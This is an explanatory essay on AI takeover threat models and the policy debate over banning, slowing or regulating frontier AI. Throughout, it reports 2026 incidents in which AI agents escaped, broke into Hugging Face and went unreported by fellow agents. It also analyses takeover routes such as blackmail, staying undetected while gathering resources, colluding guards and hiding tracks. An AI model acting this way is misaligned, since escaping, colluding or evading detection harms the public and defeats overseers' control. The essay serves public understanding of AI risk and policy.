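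Some people worry about AI overpowering human institutions slowly rather than quickly. According to Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is fairly unworried about rogue superintelligence. He fears that a few companies will use very powerful AI in ways that enfeeble the public. On this view, who controls the AI is as important as whether anyone controls it.

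### How much winning depends on intelligence

The fast route assumes that a much more intelligent system would usually get its way. Hanania has argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, and Casper also suspects that the ceiling may not be very high. In games, the value of extra skill depends on the game. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because careful play is enough to force a draw, but a strong chess program beats every human. Politics and war have far more possibilities than chess, but luck and missing information also matter more, and an AI can't work out by thinking alone what a general will decide tomorrow.

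People who think AI could overpower human institutions reply that small advantages add up. An AI with a 55% chance of winning any one contest is barely better than its rival, but over about a thousand independent contests it would have a roughly 99.9% chance of winning the majority. An AI no cleverer than a good human strategist could also gain an advantage by running a million copies of itself and thinking much faster. But small advantages add up only if the AI can recover from its losses. A trading firm can get rich while losing 45% of its trades, whereas a single failure that people notice might be enough to end an AI's coup.

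Even a very large advantage in one skill, such as persuasion, may not be enough to take power. The programmer in the GitHub case only had to accept a change to some code, whereas an officer who ignores an order risks prison, has colleagues to consult and has probably been trained to resist pressure. An AI that could win over any officer would still have to find the right one, keep the conversation secret, and give the officer a task that would help it take power. If it had an even chance at each step, the plan would work one time in eight.

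The takeover argument doesn't depend on persuasion, because an AI that was bad at it could pay people or blackmail them instead. Disproving one step defeats the argument only if the AI has no alternative to that step, so the steps most worth testing are the ones every takeover would need, such as staying undetected while gathering resources.

### Needing people

Every route also depends on physical infrastructure. People run the mines, power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed them would soon stop running. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, and the world has about 3.6 billion workers. For robots to match the number of workers would take nearly ten doublings, or almost ten years at one doubling a year. If robots could build robot factories and double every three months, it would take about two and a half years.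 An AI could manage with fewer robots if its only goal were to keep its own computers running.

This is a good argument against sudden extermination, and "AI 2027" accepts it, which is why Consensus-1 waits until 2030. It is a weaker argument against takeover, because an AI that needs workers can pay them, as companies do, and they may not know or care who is ultimately giving the orders.

The need for cooperation has usually limited would-be rulers, as Tom Davidson of Forethought says of coups in AXRP episode 46 (2025). Ghana's rulers needed other parts of society to cooperate for the country to function well, but sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". That claim describes the end of the process, and until then people can strike, refuse to cooperate and vote, and a cautious AI has a reason to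 keep them happy.

### Rival AIs and the rule of law

Defenders will have AI too, and probably more computers to run it on. Hinton replies, as Egan reports, that "the attacker only needs to be successful once" while the defender has to succeed every time. He is right about a single break-in, but a takeover requires many steps, and detecting any one of them could be enough to alert the defender. If each of 20 steps carried an independent 5% chance of detection, the attacker would stay hidden throughout only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

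Shulman replies, more worryingly, that AI guards don't help if they all work together toward the same takeover. Kokotajlo expects between one and five companies to run perhaps ten distinct "minds" in enormous numbers of copies, so a million guards might all make the same judgment. The incident at OpenAI supports this concern. Most of the agents ran on one model, and none of them reported the attack to a person. A guard built from a different model, trained by other people, would be more useful, but it needs to be good enough to understand what it is watching, and the most capable models may come from only a few similar training methods.

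The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hanania ranks with Pinker among the smartest critics of AI doom he knows, extends the argument about rivals. He has long held that progress comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so no single system should get far ahead of the rest. He also thinks machines' respect for the law matters more than whether they share human values. AIs with different goals, he argues, would need property rights and contracts to deal with each other, and violating people's rights would make the AIs' own rights less secure.

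I find this persuasive as long as people and AIs depend on the same courts, but history is less reassuring about what happens when they don't. European settlers kept contracts with one another quite reliably while breaking treaties with indigenous peoples, and breaking those treaties didn't make their own property less secure. Hanson's argument would be stronger if nobody could separate the rules that protect people from the rules that protect machines.

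### Whether people would respond in time

A final reason for hope is that early failures would scare people into acting. Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support, since the break-in at Hugging Face led to outside investigations and a brief from a UN panel.

Agents began getting loose inside OpenAI in May. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things had been much worse. A reasonably full account came about three months after the first escapes, in a case where the agents could still be stopped.

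A three-month investigation would be tolerable if AI capability changed slowly. But Gibbs reports that Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. If so, the investigation of one generation of models might end after the next had arrived.

The warning signs may also become harder to recognise. Russell told ERR that agents stealing information have so far behaved like children robbing a bank, and that it is only a matter of time before they hide their tracks well. He expects some of the trouble to look like ordinary crime. Agents told to make a profit might steal inside information and trade on it, which he thinks could set off a worldwide economic crash. Regulators would see the first such case as insider trading by software, and would probably fine the software's owner.

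## Should development be stopped, slowed or left to run?

By December 2026, proposals ranged from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to letting AI companies police themselves. Supporters of a ban think even the most careful developer wouldn't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Others want to slow development because they think safety work could keep up with AI if it had more time. A third group would regulate the companies without limiting their speed, and some people would mostly leave them alone.

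### Stopping

The Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement does not cover how the prohibition would be enforced.

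Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued for a treaty in an essay for the magazine Persuasion. "A Narrow Path", a plan he co-wrote in 2024, would forbid superintelligence for 20 years, along with some steps towards it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. The law would bind the leading companies, which are American, but not their foreign rivals.

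A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds one, so it must limit something that inspectors can measure earlier. MIRI's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, limits computing power. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed. People could keep using existing AI, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor.

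The 16-chip rule makes sense if one works out how long cheating would take. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would reach the upper limit in

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would get there in a month. It would draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a hospital might, so satellite pictures and electricity records could easily miss it. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to count, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones, but chips that people already own are harder to trace.

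The limit also becomes less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, which is roughly the recent rate, then after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many now. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is much harder to verify, since people can do research on a whiteboard, and governments would have to restrict what scientists may study. MIRI thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accepts that they lack the political will.

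If a small country refused to join, the others could stop selling it chips. MIRI's draft also allows stronger measures as a last resort, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nobody could safely do this to China or the United States. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

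The same group's "AI 2040: Plan A" describes how such a deal might go. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor's *View* says it includes a joint pause of a couple of years, with some "pretty far-out ways" of catching cheats, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

Leaders haven't behaved like that so far. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. But the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller version of the same idea.

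### Slowing

The call to slow down came largely from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and Shane Legg of DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

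The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Some went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints about the request, including that it was naive about China and that the industry was trying to write its own rules. Critics also asked why the companies needed Washington's help to stop work they could stop themselves. Part of the answer is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers and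 staff to the rest. Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to agree on limits in private.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spend the time on alignment. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits for companies in democracies, and then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

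Christiano thinks people should probably slow AI development now and keep it slow until they have the security, governance and risk management to cut back sharply later. His third Hinton Lecture, as summarised by 80,000 Hours, covered transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what a slowdown would involve. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A company that hasn't secured its model weights can't really stop development, because whoever steals them can continue it.

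On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, plans to move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic hasn't promised to repeat them.

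Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Because false statements to investors carry legal risk, even this critic believes there was some delay.

Others doubt that Anthropic should be building these systems at all. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning everyone against it. The organisers pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of Tegmark and Pinker, who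 agree on little else about AI.

Amodei's general defence is a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined, since the answer would separate his worry about China from his other objections.

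### What a six-week delay buys

Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Only one training run has to wait. Meanwhile, staff and their existing AI agents keep testing ideas and improving post-training, and the run can use whatever they find when it starts in January. The company loses only the research speedup that the new model would have provided. If that model would have made research 6% faster, doing without it for 42 days sets research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. The 6% is an illustration rather than the project's figure, and Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.

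A rule that applies to every new model achieves much more, even if each wait is shorter. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help develop its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), by Dewi Gould and J Bostock, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such rules would delay superintelligence. Lifland used two milestones that come before superintelligence.

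| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
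| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The losses build up because slower research delays the next model, which then has to wait as well. In the simple equation for self-improvement with r = 1, capability grows at a rate c. If researchers may only use models that are at least L years old, the equation becomes

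dI/dt = c · I(t − L),

and the growth rate g is now the solution of g = c·e^(−gL). With c = 2 a year and a 60-day wait, g is about 1.55, so capability rises 4.7-fold in a year instead of 7.4-fold. With c = 10, the same wait cuts the growth rate by more than half, to about 4.7. The faster AI improves itself, the more a fixed wait slows it down, which is why Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor.

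But growth is still exponential, and Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland recommends a longer wait and caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think this would help, but that companies could cheat. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

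These figures measure only how much later something arrives. Anthropic delayed its training run to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. If it succeeds, the six-week delay will have achieved more than the three-day figure shows. The figures matter more to Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### Rules that leave the pace alone

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. The Code names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk,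 a company must say in advance what level it would accept, then test the model and hold it back if the risk is too high.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey the Act.

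The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is doubtful how far the Act covers the case that alarmed people most.

Many reformers would rather copy aviation. Air accident investigators are independent of the airline and aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. Airlines and crews also report near misses, which are much more common than crashes. The events of 2026 support this approach. 80,000 Hours lists an earlier breakout, in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June. The public learned of it in September, from independent researchers. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after reviewing 141,006 past test runs. A duty to report near misses would have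 given outsiders a chance to notice the pattern before July.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are modelled on bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that bank examiners have far more independence, whereas an AI company decides what the evaluators may see. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz praises that commitment but thinks the companies haven't fully kept it, because they have trade secrets to protect.

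The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the President's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
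- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Together, these layers would be a reasonable system if somebody enforced them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu contrasts Amodei, who said it was only "a start", with the presidential adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as finished. The OpenAI incident is a reason to doubt the first two layers especially, because one of the company's teams saw agents using a message board in May and the warning didn't get through.

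Congress could make some of this compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require incident reports and let the government shut systems down in an emergency. Mowshowitz worries in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would permanently stop states from passing their own rules and leave enforcement to a federal official who might not be interested.

Rob Wiblin counts the votes for AI legislation in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the November elections Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so a law Trump opposes would need about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks compulsory incident reporting might get that many, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly wouldn't.

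### The case for carrying on

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes all rules. The critic who answered Miotti in Persuasion supports independent testing and approval for the more powerful systems, but thinks a ban would deprive people of the tools they need most. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but the same AI could design a vaccine against it, or help to deal with climate change or an asteroid. Amodei's version of this argument is personal, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

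The disagreement depends on how much a delay would lower the risk that AI kills everyone, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. Christiano would presumably think a well-used year lowers it by far more than that, whereas Pinker would call the whole risk imaginary. The calculation favours speed, because new medicines would still need trials and because it leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity died out.

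Supporters of a pause add that it wouldn't take away the AI people already have. Semafor argues that present abilities could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped today. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". The argument works for benefits that companies can get by applying existing models more widely, but it is weaker for cures that only a more capable model could find.

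The most common objection to slowing development is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies halve their pace. If China kept its present pace, it would catch up in 14 months. If having less to copy slowed it to three-quarters of that pace, it would take 28 months. American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power, so they could give up a good deal of it and stay ahead.

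The United States could therefore probably slow down by itself for a year or so without losing its lead. It couldn't do so for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary, which is why he wants a deal with China while Amodei mostly relies on domestic rules and export controls. Racing isn't a safe way to keep the lead either. Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing American companies' model weights, in which case faster American progress also helps China.

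Whoever enforces a slowdown would have a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also argues that if the rules cover only companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write them and shut out newcomers. The worry about concentrated power applies even more to MIRI's agreement, under which two governments would largely decide who may train a powerful model and what researchers may study.

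Lifland accepts that giving a government the power to block models has "many huge problems", but thinks it is better than trusting companies to judge their own risks. Without a slowdown, a few companies might end up with even more power. "AI 2040" tries to avoid both outcomes by spreading power across more companies and countries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose developing ways to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other, which could also help by reducing how much an inspector has to see. They don't want new rules to create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

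People who care most about present harms have mixed feelings about a halt to development. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger is "technofascists", but a halt could still appeal to her. The statistician Will Fithian, who wants companies to stop training frontier models immediately, argued in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams that a stop would let society "adapt to the revolutionary tech we already have". Sanders wants a national moratorium on data centres as well as a ban on superintelligence, and many of the moratorium's supporters are worried about their electricity bills.
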